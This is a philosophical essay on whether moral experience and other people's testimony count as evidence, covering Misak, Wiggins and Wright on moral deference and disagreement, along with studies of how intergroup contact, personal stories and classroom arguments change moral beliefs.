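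Karen Jones's best-known example is about inexperience. Peter is firmly against sexism but not very good at recognising it. In the passage Hills quotes from Jones's 1999 paper, he can spot flagrant cases and can sometimes see subtler ones when someone explains them. But when the women he lives with call some prospective housemates sexist, he can't always see their reasons or why those reasons count. Jones thinks he should accept the women's word.

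Peter has better grounds for trusting the women than Eleanor has for trusting her friend. He has sometimes come to see that they were right about a subtle case after they explained it to him. This gives him some evidence that they notice things he misses, which partly answers McGrath's worry about identifying experts. He is like the visitor to the physics laboratory who sees only a thin curved line where the physicist sees the track of an electron.

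One could object that Peter isn't deferring about morality, because he already believes that sexism is wrong and relies on the women only to tell him where it occurs. Sliwa doubts that we can separate accepting a moral norm from learning how to apply it. That seems right in this case, since someone who said he opposed sexism but could never recognise it would hardly have a view about it. Sliwa also warns against assuming that anyone with the relevant background must be a good judge, because a woman may see sexism in a remark where there is none.

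Eric Wiland's 2021 book about moral deference gives a more general account of what qualifies someone to judge. According to McGrath, Wiland builds on John Stuart Mill's test for ranking two pleasures, which was to ask people who have experienced both which they prefer. Wiland extends the test to pain and suffering, so that people become moral experts partly by living through good and bad things and learning how they compare. On this view, a woman who has had both a long delirium and a painful operation can tell doctors which is more important to prevent.

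McGrath objects that this counts far too much as moral experience, including breaking a toe or playing an exciting video game. She accepts that knowing what pleasures and pains are like may be an important input to moral judgement, but doubts that it is as closely tied to moral expertise as tasting wine is to expertise about wine. Wiland's comparison is also not enough to justify deference. The woman may know better than anyone which experience was worse for her, but if the doctors must decide whether to spare her the delirium by giving her another patient's bed, they cannot learn from her suffering how to weigh her interests against his.

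### How people judge those who defer

Most of this debate starts from the claim that moral deference seems odd, a claim that nobody tested for a long time. Hills mentions a 2010 study of children under ten who were vegetarians in families that ate meat. They tended to cite animal welfare as their reason, which suggests that they had not simply adopted their parents' view, though they might have adopted someone else's.

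Andow asked each of 301 people online about one kind of claim: that a painting was large, that a painting was beautiful, or that an action was immoral. They imagined basing their opinion solely on what a friend told them, or solely on firsthand experience, and rated whether they would know that the claim was true, from −100 (definitely not knowing) to 100 (definitely knowing).

When the opinion came from a friend, the average was 47 for the size of a painting but −22 for the immorality of an action. When it came from firsthand experience, the averages were 46 and 37, a difference that was not statistically significant. So participants thought that moral knowledge was possible but that a friend's word was a poor way to get it. This counts against the idea that people object to deference only because it gives them knowledge without understanding, though Andow notes that participants may not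 have distinguished the two. The high score for firsthand experience fits Misak's view, but the question assumed that someone can learn from experience that an action is immoral.

Participants also rated whether it was legitimate to rely on the friend. The average rating was −1 for claims about size and −32 for claims about immorality. People who thought that disagreement and deception were common gave lower ratings, and each of these beliefs statistically accounted for about a third of the gap between the two kinds of claim. The two shares overlap, so they can't be added. This fits Sliwa's point about controversy, but neither belief explained much of the larger gap in the ratings of knowledge.

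Shannon Brick (2024), in *Deference to Moral Testimony and (In)Authenticity*, tested Andreas Mogensen's suggestion that deferring to others on moral questions bothers us because we want people to be true to themselves. Her first study recruited 451 people. Some read that Eleanor believed her friend and gave up meat, while others read that she thought the matter through and reached the same conclusion. On a scale from 1 to 5, feelings about Eleanor averaged 3.60 when she thought it through and 2.86 when she deferred. Agreement that she was being true to herself fell further, from 3.82 to 2.50, and this partly accounted for the difference in feelings.

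A second study, with 901 participants, added a version in which Eleanor asks how to cook meat and learns that she should sear it in a pan. Participants rated their feelings about her from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral. In the cooking version, ratings averaged 4.94 whether or not she looked into the matter herself. In the moral version, they averaged 4.81 when she thought for herself and 4.11 when she deferred, so people were lukewarm about her deference but hardly condemned it.

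The comparison is also not quite fair to moral deference. The moral story says that Eleanor asked her friend "rather than thinking further", but the cooking story has no such phrase, so participants may have marked her down partly for laziness. She also changes her whole diet on her friend's word in the moral story, but only her use of a pan in the cooking story. And even if people do dislike deference because it seems inauthentic, they may be wrong to. Mogensen himself doubts that the ideal of authenticity survives scrutiny. If it doesn't, the oddity of moral deference would be a poor reason to avoid it. Brick thinks we can't settle this until we know what people mean by being true to oneself. Perhaps they suspect that Eleanor cares more about her friend's opinion than about animals.

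### Evidence, or a reason to look again

A pragmatist could say that another person's verdict is itself evidence, or only that it is a reason to look again. Misak can hardly deny that it is evidence. On Misak's account, the older teacher's horror at the reading of the marks is evidence for the teacher, and it is hard to see why it would stop being evidence when the teacher tells someone else about it. A thermometer reading, after all, is evidence for anyone who hears of it. So Misak should reject the third premise of the argument against cognitivism.

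She can still explain why we ask for reasons. The new teacher has only a verdict, and he doesn't know where it came from. His colleague may have watched a boy try to smile when his name came last. She may dislike the head, or she may be repeating what somebody said in the staff room, in which case her word adds nothing to theirs. This makes her remark about cruelty harder to assess than her remark about the time, which she has no motive to distort and which he can check with a watch. By asking why she thinks so, he learns how good his evidence is and also begins to understand. Sliwa notes that we ask the same question about non-moral matters, to make sure the speaker has thought the problem through.

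How much the verdict should count then depends on whether looking again would help. Once the colleague has described the boy's smile, the new teacher can watch for it at the next reading, and her opinion may then add little to what he has seen. But Peter could keep looking at the would-be members without noticing what the women notice, and the girl whose friends are teasing a newcomer has reason to distrust whatever she sees. For both of them, another person's verdict may be the best evidence available. If they set it aside until they could see the reasons for themselves, they would be ignoring evidence, which Misak says a believer must not do.

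Such deference still differs from the method of authority that Peirce criticised, in which an institution decides what everyone will think. Peter would have reason to stop relying on the women if the cases they had called sexist repeatedly turned out not to be sexist once he understood them. Someone who follows an authority whatever happens would keep following it even then.

The new teacher's next step depends on how much time he has. If he has to read out the marks tomorrow, his colleague's word is a good enough reason to ask the head to postpone the reading. If he has until the end of term, he should sit at the back of the room and watch.

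## When people's moral experiences disagree

If the new teacher sits at the back of the room, he may see what his colleague saw, a boy who hears his name last and tries to smile. Suppose the man next to him went to a strict boarding school and is grateful for it. This man sees the same smile, but to him the boy seems to be learning to take bad news well. Neither man chose his reaction, and each leaves surer of what he already thought.

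Cases like this suggest the most serious objection to treating moral experience as evidence. What strikes people as right or wrong varies with how they grew up, so their experience may only confirm what they already believe. Variation alone would be a limited problem, since two thermometers can disagree even though both respond to the temperature. Self-confirmation is worse because, if the strict teacher's belief in toughness produces the experience that seems to support it, he would have had that experience whether or not the reading was cruel, and so it can't help him find out whether it was.

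### Misak's explanations

In her 2000 book, Misak argues that people who believe in moral truth can explain a good deal of moral disagreement by pointing to different background beliefs, a kind of moral blindness, and scarcity. She adds that our theory of how moral judgements go wrong is much weaker than scientists' theory of how observations go wrong. These explanations of disagreement are useful only if they do more than redescribe it, so each should rely on something we could discover without first deciding who is right.

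Background beliefs sometimes pass this test. The strict teacher may think that reading marks aloud makes pupils work harder and that they soon forget the embarrassment. The school can check this by following the pupils for a term, and if the two men disagreed only about this, they should then agree. But he may instead believe that hardship is good for children even if it achieves nothing else. He would then approve of the reading because of that belief, but knowing this would tell us little more than that he approves.

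The same goes for moral blindness. To find out whether the strict teacher is missing something, we could ask both men which pupils were upset, then ask the pupils privately. If the strict teacher overlooked most of them, he was blind to something, and we know this without deciding that the reading is wrong. If he noticed them all and still thinks the practice healthy, calling him blind means only that we disagree with him.

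Scarcity can produce disagreement in two ways. A people who cannot feed everyone through the winter may think it right to let a newborn die, which horrifies people who have always had enough. If both accept that a family should save as many of its children as it can, they disagree much less than it seemed. Scarcity also gives people something to gain from their moral views. If two villages share a well that is running dry, each will easily persuade itself that it owns the well. This is a reason to distrust both villages' claims, but it doesn't show who owns the well.

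The weakness of our theory of moral error mainly explains why moral disagreements last. Two astronomers who disagree about a faint star can check the air, the lens and their own tiredness, and they know roughly how far each could mislead them. Two brothers who disagree about an inheritance know that self-interest distorts judgement, but not by how much. We should therefore expect moral disputes to last even if they have right answers. But we should expect the same if they have none, since there would then be no errors to have a theory about, and this is a problem for Misak.

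### Seeing through a theory

Misak answers the charge of self-confirmation by pointing out that scientists' theories also influence what they observe. A physicist's training affects what she sees in photographs of particle tracks but does not fully determine it, since a track sometimes curves in a way she did not expect.

But scientists have sometimes seen things that weren't there because they expected to see them. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, N-rays, which he detected by watching a faint light grow brighter. Many of his colleagues saw the effect too. Then the American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's darkened laboratory and secretly removed the prism that supposedly bent the rays, but the observations continued as before.

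Wood changed something that the observations should have depended on, and found that it made no difference. We can test moral reactions in a similar way, by changing something that should make no difference. Suppose the strict teacher reads an account of the same scene in which the boy is his own son, and is appalled. His first reaction must then have depended partly on whose child it was. The test assumes that it doesn't matter morally whose child it is, but the teacher may well accept that. However, a teacher who would happily put his own son through the reading passes the test and may still be wrong.

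### Disagreement that survives agreement on the facts

Some people disagree even when they have the same facts and no obvious bias. *The Burden of Total Experience and Epistemic Abstinence* (Althorpe, 2019) discusses such cases, starting from the political philosopher John Rawls's list of reasons why reasonable people disagree. One of these is that a person's whole life so far affects how she assesses evidence and weighs values. Althorpe distinguishes this from disagreement caused by messy evidence. Two meteorologists may make different forecasts from the same confusing data for reasons that have little to do with their childhoods. But two citizens may agree on all the statistics about poverty and climate change and still disagree about which problem should come first, because one grew up in federal housing and the other spent weekends camping and hiking.

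Misak could welcome this example. If the two citizens have lived through different things, they have different evidence, and they can reasonably reach different conclusions until they share it. Althorpe also discusses Benjamin Lay, who opposed slavery in the eighteenth century, when most people around him accepted it. The atrocities he had seen in Barbados helped form his view, so his upbringing had not settled in advance what he would think. But the planters in Barbados saw such atrocities too, and most of them went on owning slaves.

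Althorpe doubts that people can fully share evidence of this kind. For example, a Jewish woman whose family suffered persecution may be averse to any hint of paternalism in government. She may be unable to convey her reasons, partly because no single event produced the aversion and partly because it depends on feelings her listeners have never had. Althorpe concludes that someone in her position can remain confident that her belief is true and still have good reason not to impose it on others.

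This is a sensible position for a citizen, but stopping there would be uncomfortable for Misak, who holds that an experience can bear on our beliefs only if other people can reproduce it or the person who had it can communicate it to some extent. Inquiry could do nothing to resolve a disagreement that rested entirely on experiences nobody could convey.

Misak accepts that some disagreements have no right answer. One of her examples is whether it is better to give to Oxfam or to a more local charity, which is similar to the choice between relieving poverty and protecting the environment. So people who disagree also need some way to tell whether their question has a right answer.

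### Wiggins's demand

Wiggins requires that what strikes one person must be able to strike others, unless she can explain why it can't. The shopkeeper and the believer in a holy book had trouble meeting this requirement, which also addresses disagreement between people's moral experiences. In the passage Misak quotes, Wiggins holds that someone who can't meet it is either wrong or has no protection from the idea that there is "just nothing at issue".

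A person whose moral experience nobody shares should try to explain the disagreement. She can check whether the others are badly placed to see what she saw or have made a mistake, as a court does when witnesses conflict. She can also check whether she has made a mistake herself. If she finds none of these, she should begin to suspect that the question has no answer.

Wiggins does not require her to win everybody over, and doing so would not be enough, because he says that her grounds should have "non-random efficacy in securing agreement". If the head of the school threatens to sack anyone who objects to reading out the marks, he may get agreement, but his grounds for thinking the practice fair will have played no part in producing it. Agreement that comes from giving every child the same training is suspect for the same reason.

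The possibility that nothing is at issue is a bigger threat to Misak than to many other believers in moral truth. Wright (1995), in *Truth in Ethics*, compares morality with comedy. People may disagree forever about whether a joke is funny, and we then hesitate to call either opinion true. It makes no sense to suppose that the joke really is funny but human beings could never tell. In science, many people would accept that two groups of researchers could start from different assumptions, make no mistakes, and reach incompatible theories. One group might still have been lucky enough to find the truth. Someone who thinks right and wrong depend on the will of God can say the same about morality, but Wright expects many people to find morality closer to comedy.

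Wright thinks superassertibility can play the part of truth in areas where no truth lies beyond what people can recognise. A statement is superassertible if someone could have grounds for it that would survive any amount of further scrutiny and information. This is very close to what Misak means by an indefeasible belief. Suppose the two teachers carried their inquiry as far as it could go, made no mistakes, and still disagreed about the reading. Misak could not say that one of them had hit on the truth by luck, because neither belief would have prevailed. On her account, a moral question has an answer only if inquiry would not end in such a deadlock, and nobody knows how many moral questions meet that condition.

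Wiggins also holds that convergence is a mark of truth, which *Truth, Marks of Truth, and Conditionals* (2022) doubts. The paper proposes instead that a claim can be true or false only if different speakers can attach the same sense to it and know that they are doing so. This is worth checking before considering convergence. If the strict teacher uses "cruel" only for harm inflicted out of malice, and the new teacher uses it for any needless humiliation, they may both be right about the reading. Once they agree on a meaning, though, they still need to find out who is right, and the paper's proposal doesn't help them do that.

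### The sadist and his victim

Misak discusses a sadist who thinks his abuse did great good. His victim disagrees, and to meet Wiggins's demand, she must explain why he doesn't see what she sees. She could say that he treated her as a mere means to his ends, but this is a moral claim, like Misak's other replies to him, and he will reject it. It seems we can explain his mistake only by first assuming that he made one.

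The victim can challenge some of the sadist's view without moral premises. If he thinks that she didn't really mind, she can correct him by telling him what it was like. She can also point out that he enjoyed himself, and that people are poor judges of acts they benefit from. He may reply that people are also poor judges of acts that hurt them, as a child may hate a nurse for giving her an injection. A bystander who sides with the victim must think that her pain counts against the act in a way that his pleasure does not count for it. But the sadist may know exactly how much he hurt her, and probably enjoyed the act for that reason. If so, he need not have missed any fact about what happened, and only a moral premise can show that his indifference was a mistake.

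In other subjects too, we explain people's mistakes by relying on the subject itself. An optician needs a theory of colour to explain why a man confuses red with green. But the colour-blind man can check that he is missing something. If he gives the same pile of socks to several people separately, and they all sort it into the same two heaps, he has good reason to think that they can detect a difference he can't. The sadist can also discover that other people sort acts consistently, and may even learn to predict their verdicts well, but he will conclude only that they object to causing pain, which he already knew.

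The victim's explanation therefore gives her a reason to keep her belief, but it may give the sadist no reason to abandon his. This is enough for Wiggins, who asks her only to explain the sadist's failure. But the sadist can also offer an explanation, by saying that other people are too squeamish to appreciate cruelty.

But he has to explain away the reactions of nearly everyone else, including people who gain nothing by agreeing with her, while she has to explain away only those of one man with an obvious motive. The number of people on her side is strong evidence only if their reactions did not all come from the same source and nobody has excluded dissenters from the count.

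### Leaving witnesses out

In her book, Misak argues that people who ignore the experience of a race, a sex or a class are using a bad method as well as committing an injustice. On her view, a true belief has to survive everyone's experience. So if the men who run an office decide what counts as harassment without asking the women who work there, they may happen to get it right, but they have left out the people most likely to show them if they are wrong. This criticism doesn't assume that women and men are equals, so Misak can use it against someone who denies this.

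Misak has in mind Carl Schmitt (1888–1985), a German legal theorist who joined the Nazi party in 1933. Schmitt thought that politics rests on the distinction between friend and enemy. He also held that a democracy needs a homogeneous people and must, if necessary, eliminate whatever is foreign to it. Misak fears that philosophers who have given up on moral truth can only tell Schmitt that they are on the other side.

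She replies that Schmitt presents his view as correct and argues for it, so he has the commitments of a believer and can't dismiss people's experience in advance merely because they are outsiders. If he answers that he doesn't claim to be right and has simply chosen his side, he gives nobody a reason to join him. If he says instead that outsiders' reactions show only what is good for outsiders, he is making a claim about what their experience is evidence for, and he could hardly defend it without listening to some of them.

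Rydenfelt doubts that merely having beliefs commits anyone to being open to everyone's experience, and he uses one of Misak's own arguments against her. The philosophers Karl-Otto Apel and Jürgen Habermas had argued that anyone who communicates presupposes norms that lead to democracy. Misak replied that some people plainly communicate without presupposing them. Rydenfelt thinks it is just as plain that some people hold beliefs without this openness. Misak can again treat openness as a norm that such believers violate, but she would still have to persuade Schmitt that it covers outsiders' experience.

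Rydenfelt also reports objections by Eric MacGilvray, who argues that people feel no doubt as long as their beliefs serve their purposes, so they don't need everyone's arguments. MacGilvray also says that we don't follow democratic procedures when we make important decisions. Rydenfelt answers that Misak's principle is probably about free expression and access to different points of view, not voting. He adds that if the principle holds, it seems to apply to every kind of inquiry. Robert Talisse has defended democracy in this more general way.

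Yet a chemist can rely on a few measurements of a liquid's boiling point because she has good reason to think that other people would get the same result. People judging whether a practice is cruel have less reason to assume this, because those subjected to it often notice things that others miss. After forty-nine teachers have commented on the reading of the marks, hearing from a pupil at the bottom of the list for the first time may add much more than hearing from another teacher.

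So seeking the truth requires us not to exclude people for reasons unrelated to what they are in a position to notice, though it doesn't require us to hear everyone. This principle is too weak for Misak's political argument, since a king could follow it by listening carefully to all his subjects and still decide alone. She could reply that subjects who fear a king seldom tell him what they think. That is probably true, but it is a point about fear and doesn't follow from the nature of belief.

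### Five witnesses or one upbringing

Some invented figures show how much it matters whether witnesses are independent. Suppose that people are horrified by 70 per cent of the wrong acts they see and by 40 per cent of the innocent ones. One person's horror is then 1.75 times as likely if the act was wrong as if it was innocent (0.70 ÷ 0.40), so it raises the odds that the act was wrong by the same factor. Someone who started with even odds should now think the act about 64 per cent likely to have been wrong.

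If five independent witnesses are horrified, we multiply by 1.75 five times, which gives about 16.4. Witnesses are independent if, once we know whether the act was wrong, knowing one person's reaction doesn't help us predict the others'. If five people have learned to react identically from the same upbringing, the other four reactions add no evidence to the first.

A witness's lack of horror is also evidence. By the same figures, 30 per cent of people stay calm when they see a wrong act and 60 per cent stay calm when they see an innocent one, so a witness's calm halves the odds that the act was wrong.

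| Witnesses | Odds of wrongness multiplied by | Even odds become |
|---|---|---|
| One horrified | 1.75 | 64 per cent |
| Five horrified, independent | 16.4 | 94 per cent |
| Five horrified, copies of one upbringing | 1.75 | 64 per cent |
| Four horrified and one calm, independent | 4.7 | 82 per cent |

If someone leaves out the calm witness in the last row, the remaining four appear to multiply the odds by 9.4, twice what they should. If he searches a large town until he finds five horrified people and reports only those five, their agreement is almost no evidence that the act was wrong, because he could have found them either way.

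The calculation does not resolve the objection about upbringing, because nobody could measure the 70 and 40 per cent without already knowing which acts are wrong. If horror were equally common whether or not an act was wrong, even a thousand independent witnesses who felt it would provide no evidence that the act was wrong. But if such reactions are even slightly more common when an act is wrong, agreement between people with different upbringings is much stronger evidence than agreement between people with the same upbringing.

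### From surviving so far to surviving for good

Suppose all five independent witnesses reacted with horror, when any of them could have reacted differently and weakened the belief that the act was wrong. On these figures, there is still about a 6 per cent chance that the belief is false. More witnesses could reduce that chance as far as we like, but not to zero.

That small remainder matters less than the assumption that the witnesses are independent. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the five share some training that would make them all horrified whatever they saw. Their agreement then multiplies the odds by only about 2.3 instead of 16.4. With ten horrified witnesses out of ten, the figure falls to about 1.25, which is lower than for one witness. Each independent witness would be horrified by only seven wrong acts in ten, so all ten would be unlikely to react even to a wrong act.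 Their unanimity therefore suggests that they had the same training.

A belief can survive for centuries among people who think alike and refuse to hear anyone else, as the belief that slavery was acceptable did among slave owners. Schmitt's homogeneous people would produce the same kind of unanimity. How long a belief has lasted is therefore a poor guide to whether it is indefeasible. It is more useful to ask which experiences could have counted against it, and whether the people who had them were free to report them.

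Even a belief that has withstood every objection so far may fail against new ones. To estimate the chance of that, we would have to assume that future witnesses will be like past ones. That assumption is often reasonable for litmus paper but riskier in ethics, where the next witnesses may be people nobody previously thought to ask. The belief that it is wrong to torture children for fun has survived among people who agree about little else, and there is no obvious group left to ask who might overturn it. The belief that it is fair to read out the marks has survived mainly among teachers. To test it further, the school should ask the pupils separately and in private, before they have heard one another's answers.

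## Whether contact, stories and arguments change moral beliefs

Asking the pupils will help only if the teachers can change their minds. Misak thinks that experience does change moral beliefs. In her 2000 book she gives the example of Robben Island, the South African prison that held Nelson Mandela and other opponents of apartheid, where some of the white warders came to think differently after years of contact with the prisoners.

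### The warders of Robben Island

Experience might correct a moral belief by showing that a factual belief behind it is wrong. In an account published by The Forgiveness Project, a former prisoner recalls that he and the others had to convince the warders they were not violent men. A warder who expected terrorists and met a courteous lawyer could see every day that he was wrong about what the prisoners were like, and that mistaken belief was part of why he thought they deserved harsh treatment.

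But the same warder could have concluded only that Mandela was exceptional. He would then have treated one prisoner better and gone on thinking that white people should rule the country. We also don't know how many warders changed, or how many of them would have mellowed with age anyway.

Different men also served as warders at different times. In a passage from *Long Walk to Freedom* that appears in Caracas Chronicles' *Mandela sez* (2004), Mandela says that when Colonel Badenhorst took command in the early 1970s, younger, coarser men whom Badenhorst had picked replaced the old warders on the island. So if the guards were kinder or harsher in one year than in another, this may have been because they were different people.

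In an experiment, researchers can avoid these problems by deciding at random who meets whom. The two groups should then be alike at the start, so any large difference between them afterwards is probably due to the meetings.

### Meeting people from another group

Most of the relevant experiments are about prejudice. Prejudice usually comes with beliefs about how a group deserves to be treated, but it also includes dislike, so it is not exactly a moral belief. In 1954 the psychologist Gordon Allport proposed that contact between groups reduces prejudice if the groups have equal status, share a goal, cooperate, and have the support of the authorities, conditions that are almost all missing in a prison.

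*A Meta-Analytic Test of Intergroup Contact Theory* (Pettigrew and Tropp, 2006) combined 515 studies with 250,089 participants from 38 countries. People who had more contact with a group tended to be less prejudiced against it. The average correlation was about −0.21, so differences in contact accounted for only about 4 per cent of the differences in prejudice. But more contact went with less prejudice in 94 per cent of the samples, and contact seemed to reduce prejudice even without Allport's conditions.

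Only about one sample in twenty came from a true experiment. In the others, prejudiced people may have avoided contact. Pettigrew and Tropp checked this and found a stronger correlation among people who had no choice about the contact (−0.28) than among those who had some choice (−0.19). They also tested whether journals had published mainly successful studies. Most of the tests were reassuring, but one reduced the overall correlation to almost nothing.

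*The contact hypothesis re-evaluated* (Paluck, Green and Green, 2019) used much stricter criteria. It included only the 27 studies it found that assigned contact at random and measured its effects at least a day later. On average, contact reduced prejudice by 0.39 standard deviations, a much larger effect than disgust had on moral judgements. But the larger studies tended to find smaller effects, which suggests that some small studies with disappointing results were never published. In the three studies with analysis plans fixed in advance, the average effect was 0.016 standard deviations. Paluck and colleagues also point out that none of the studies of racial or ethnic contact included anyone over 25.

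In one of those three studies, Alexandra Scacco and Shana Warren gave 16 weeks of computer lessons to young Christian and Muslim men in northern Nigeria. Prejudice was no lower in the mixed classes than in the separate ones. Men in mixed classes discriminated less than men in separate classes, but only because those in separate classes had begun to discriminate more than men who took no lessons.

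Researchers have since registered many more experiments in advance. Lowe (2025), in *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?*, combined 41 of them, with 39,623 participants in 23 countries. In the experiments that separated contact from the rest of the programme, the average effect was 0.08 standard deviations, which is like raising the share of people who give a tolerant answer from 50 to 54 per cent. Face-to-face programmes that met all four of Allport's conditions did no better. Lowe's estimates imply that about a quarter of future programmes would make relations slightly worse.

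A newer analysis is more encouraging. In *Reducing Prejudice*, Clochard (2026) combined 61 papers on face-to-face contact, both registered and unregistered, and found an average effect of 0.29 standard deviations, or 0.15 for the registered studies alone. He found signs that researchers had favoured analyses that gave significant results, but the effect remained positive after he corrected for this.

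So contact probably reduces prejudice on average, though not by much. These results support Misak, who claims only that such changes happen. But if some warders gave up their belief in apartheid, they were very unusual.

### Christians and Muslims on the same team

An average also doesn't show which beliefs changed, and this matters more for Misak than the size of the effect. *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq* (Mousa, 2020) reports an experiment with Christian footballers whom the Islamic State had driven from their homes. Many Christians in the area suspected their Muslim neighbours of having helped the group. Mousa recruited 42 Christian teams for two-month leagues and randomly assigned each team in the experiment three extra players, either all Muslims or all Christians. She had results for 183 to 459 Christian players, depending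 on the measure.

The Christians with Muslim teammates were 26 percentage points more likely to vote to give a sportsmanship prize to a Muslim on another team, and 13 points more likely to agree to join a mixed team the next season. Six months after the league ended, they were 49 points more likely to be training with Muslims. But they were not detectably more likely to use a voucher for a restaurant in mainly Muslim Mosul, or to come to a mixed dinner. They felt no more comfortable about having Muslim neighbours, and blamed Muslim civilians just as much for what Christians had suffered.

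This is disappointing for anyone hoping to reunite Iraq, but it is a more sensible response to evidence than it looks. A player who gets to know three Muslims learns a lot about them and only a little about strangers in Mosul. His teammates were also not typical, because the Islamic State had displaced all the Muslim players too. Knowing three trustworthy Muslims would refute a belief that no Muslim could be trusted, but it would give him little reason to change his mind if he believed only that some Muslims had collaborated.

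However, Mousa also found that players on mixed teams became more tolerant of Muslim strangers if their team reached the final. People tend to like those they win with, but reaching a final is no evidence about strangers. Perhaps the successful teams cooperated better, so their players saw more of one another's good qualities, but they would still have learned mainly about their teammates.

Lowe finds the same pattern across experiments, with larger effects on how people treat those they have met than on how they regard the whole group. In one experiment he describes, Norwegian soldiers shared rooms during eight weeks of training. Those with a roommate from an ethnic minority came to think better of immigrants' work ethic, but not to think that immigrants make Norway a better place to live. Sharing a room let them see how hard a roommate worked, but it gave them little evidence about how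 immigration affects the country.

Contact did worse in a study in Lebanon. Mousa, Naumann and Scacco (2025), in *Intergroup Contact, Empathy Education, and Refugee-Native Integration*, worked with 887 young Syrians and Lebanese in a 12-week psychological support programme. About half had no friend from the other group. The researchers randomly assigned most of them to mixed or separate classes, and to extra lessons on either empathy or health. The mixed classes hardly affected prejudice. About a month after the programme, young people from mixed classes were 5 to 10 percentage points less likely to go to an event celebrating the other group's culture, and the Lebanese participants accounted for the whole drop.

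The empathy lessons reduced prejudice modestly, and more of the Lebanese who took them said that Syrian refugees should be allowed to stay. The lessons did not discuss the conflict between Syrians and Lebanese, so they taught no facts about it. They may have made the young people better at noticing what others felt, or only taught them which answers were expected. Mousa and colleagues recorded attendance at the events partly because they worried that participants would just learn the "right" answer, but the gains they report from the empathy lessons all come from the questionnaires.

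### Stories on the doorstep

If contact works partly by letting people hear about one another's lives, a story alone might have some of the same effect. A now-retracted 2014 study in the journal *Science* seemed to show this, reporting that a short conversation with a gay canvasser had a lasting effect on voters' support for same-sex marriage. The journal retracted it in May 2015, and the lead author said the original data no longer existed, according to PBS's *Face-to-face canvassing reduces transgender prejudice, study says*.

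Broockman and Kalla, who had exposed the problems in that study, went on to run a real test, published as *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016). They had 56 canvassers talk to 501 voters in the Miami area. About half the voters had a conversation about transgender people, in which the canvasser asked them to recall a time when someone had judged them for being different. The rest talked about recycling. Broockman and Kalla found that a conversation of about ten minutes about transgender people reduced prejudice for at least three months. The reduction was greater than the change in Americans' attitudes to gay and lesbian people between 1998 and 2012, according to Science Codex's *Brief face-to-face talk can shift anti-transgender attitudes*.

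Kalla and Broockman published three larger experiments in 2020, in which 230 canvassers spoke with 6,869 voters. In the first, some canvassers only gave arguments for including unauthorised immigrants, and voters' attitudes did not change. Others gave the same arguments but also exchanged personal stories with voters, without judging them. These conversations reduced hostile attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations, and the effect lasted at least four months. In the other two experiments, the effects were 0.08 and 0.04. These results support the earlier finding, but the effect is about as small as Lowe's average for contact.

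This is somewhat encouraging for Misak, who thinks that hearing what something was like for another person is evidence. But the canvassers chose which stories to tell, and a campaigner on the other side could tell a true and equally vivid story about a woman robbed by an unauthorised immigrant. If each story moved listeners equally far in the direction the teller wanted, their beliefs would depend on which campaigner visited them.

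Emily Kubin and colleagues (2021) compared stories with facts in 15 studies that included surveys, conversations about guns, and 137 television interviews. They found that people respected a political opponent more if she supported her view with a personal experience, especially one of being harmed, than if she cited facts. Experiences of harm made her seem more rational, since everybody understands wanting to avoid harm. People also tended to doubt an opponent's facts more than her experiences.

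These results are about respect, and a person can respect someone without moving closer to her view. They also don't show that the experiences were better evidence. Suppose a woman whose brother was shot argues for stricter gun laws. Her listeners have good reason to believe her about her brother, but to know whether the laws would save lives, they need the statistics they are inclined to distrust. Still, people who respect an opponent are more likely to let her finish, which is useful if other people's experience can correct our beliefs.

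### Fifty minutes on the ethics of eating meat

Arguments made on the doorstep had no effect, but arguments may work better when people have time to think. In 2020 the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer published a study of 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes. They assigned some students an article on the ethics of eating meat and the others an article on giving to charity. The students could also watch a video on their topic, and they then discussed the topic for 50 minutes in a small group with a teaching assistant.

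Afterwards, 43 per cent of the students who had studied meat agreed that it is unethical to eat the meat of factory-farmed animals, compared with 29 per cent of the others. The researchers also obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. Among those who had studied meat, the share of purchases of at least $4.99 that included meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent, while in the other group it stayed at 52 per cent. This makes it less likely that the students had only given the answers they thought their teachers wanted, since their teachers were not watching them buy lunch.

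The same researchers repeated the study with 730 students. All of them read and discussed an argument for vegetarianism, and half also watched a film with footage from factory farms. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37 to 54 per cent, and the film made no detectable difference. Meat again made up a smaller share of what the students bought, although the researchers had receipts for only 113 of them.

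The second study suggests that students did not need shocking pictures to change their opinion. But it doesn't show that the argument persuaded them. They may have been impressed by a teaching assistant, or by discovering that several classmates were vegetarians. Neither is a good reason to think that eating meat is wrong, except to the extent that other people's verdicts are evidence.

### Whether the new belief has better support

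A change in people's moral beliefs after an experience does not show that the beliefs answer to experience in Misak's sense, because an experience can cause a belief without supporting it. Suppose a drug made people less hostile to foreigners. Anyone who took it would have new moral beliefs, and perhaps truer ones, but no better reason to hold them. A football league or a story could change moral beliefs in the same way.

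Most of these studies were not designed to test whether people were responding to evidence. The researchers wanted to reduce prejudice, so they reasonably counted any reduction as a success. To learn whether people were responding to evidence, we need to know whether different evidence would have changed their beliefs differently.

Suppose some teachers hear a boy describe how he felt when the head teacher read out his name last, and afterwards fewer of them think reading the names out this way is fair. The school could learn more about why they changed their minds by telling different groups of teachers different things.

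| What the school changes | If the teachers are responding to evidence | If the story merely influences them |
|---|---|---|
| It admits afterwards that an actor made the story up | most return to their earlier view | they keep their new view |
| It adds that 190 of the 200 pupils felt as the boy did, or that only he did | they change their minds more in the first case | the number makes no difference |
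| It has the boy describe, just as movingly, how his dog died | their view of the reading stays the same | they turn against the reading as much as before |
| It has another boy say, just as movingly, that coming last made him work harder | some move back towards thinking it fair, and more do so if other pupils agree with him | they side with whichever boy they heard last |

No single test would be enough. A teacher who learns that the story was invented might keep her new view for a good reason, if the story had reminded her of a real boy she once saw trying not to cry. Replacing the boy's story with a dull summary and expecting the same effect would also be a poor test, because the summary might leave out the details that showed what the reading was like.

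The school would first have to decide what is relevant to whether the reading is fair, but not whether it is fair. The strict teacher, who thinks hardship is good for children, may say that the pupils' distress is irrelevant. The school can avoid this dispute by varying details that nobody thinks are relevant, such as the death of the dog. If varying the dog's death changes the teachers' views as much as varying the marks does, even the new teacher should admit that his side has gained supporters for a bad reason.

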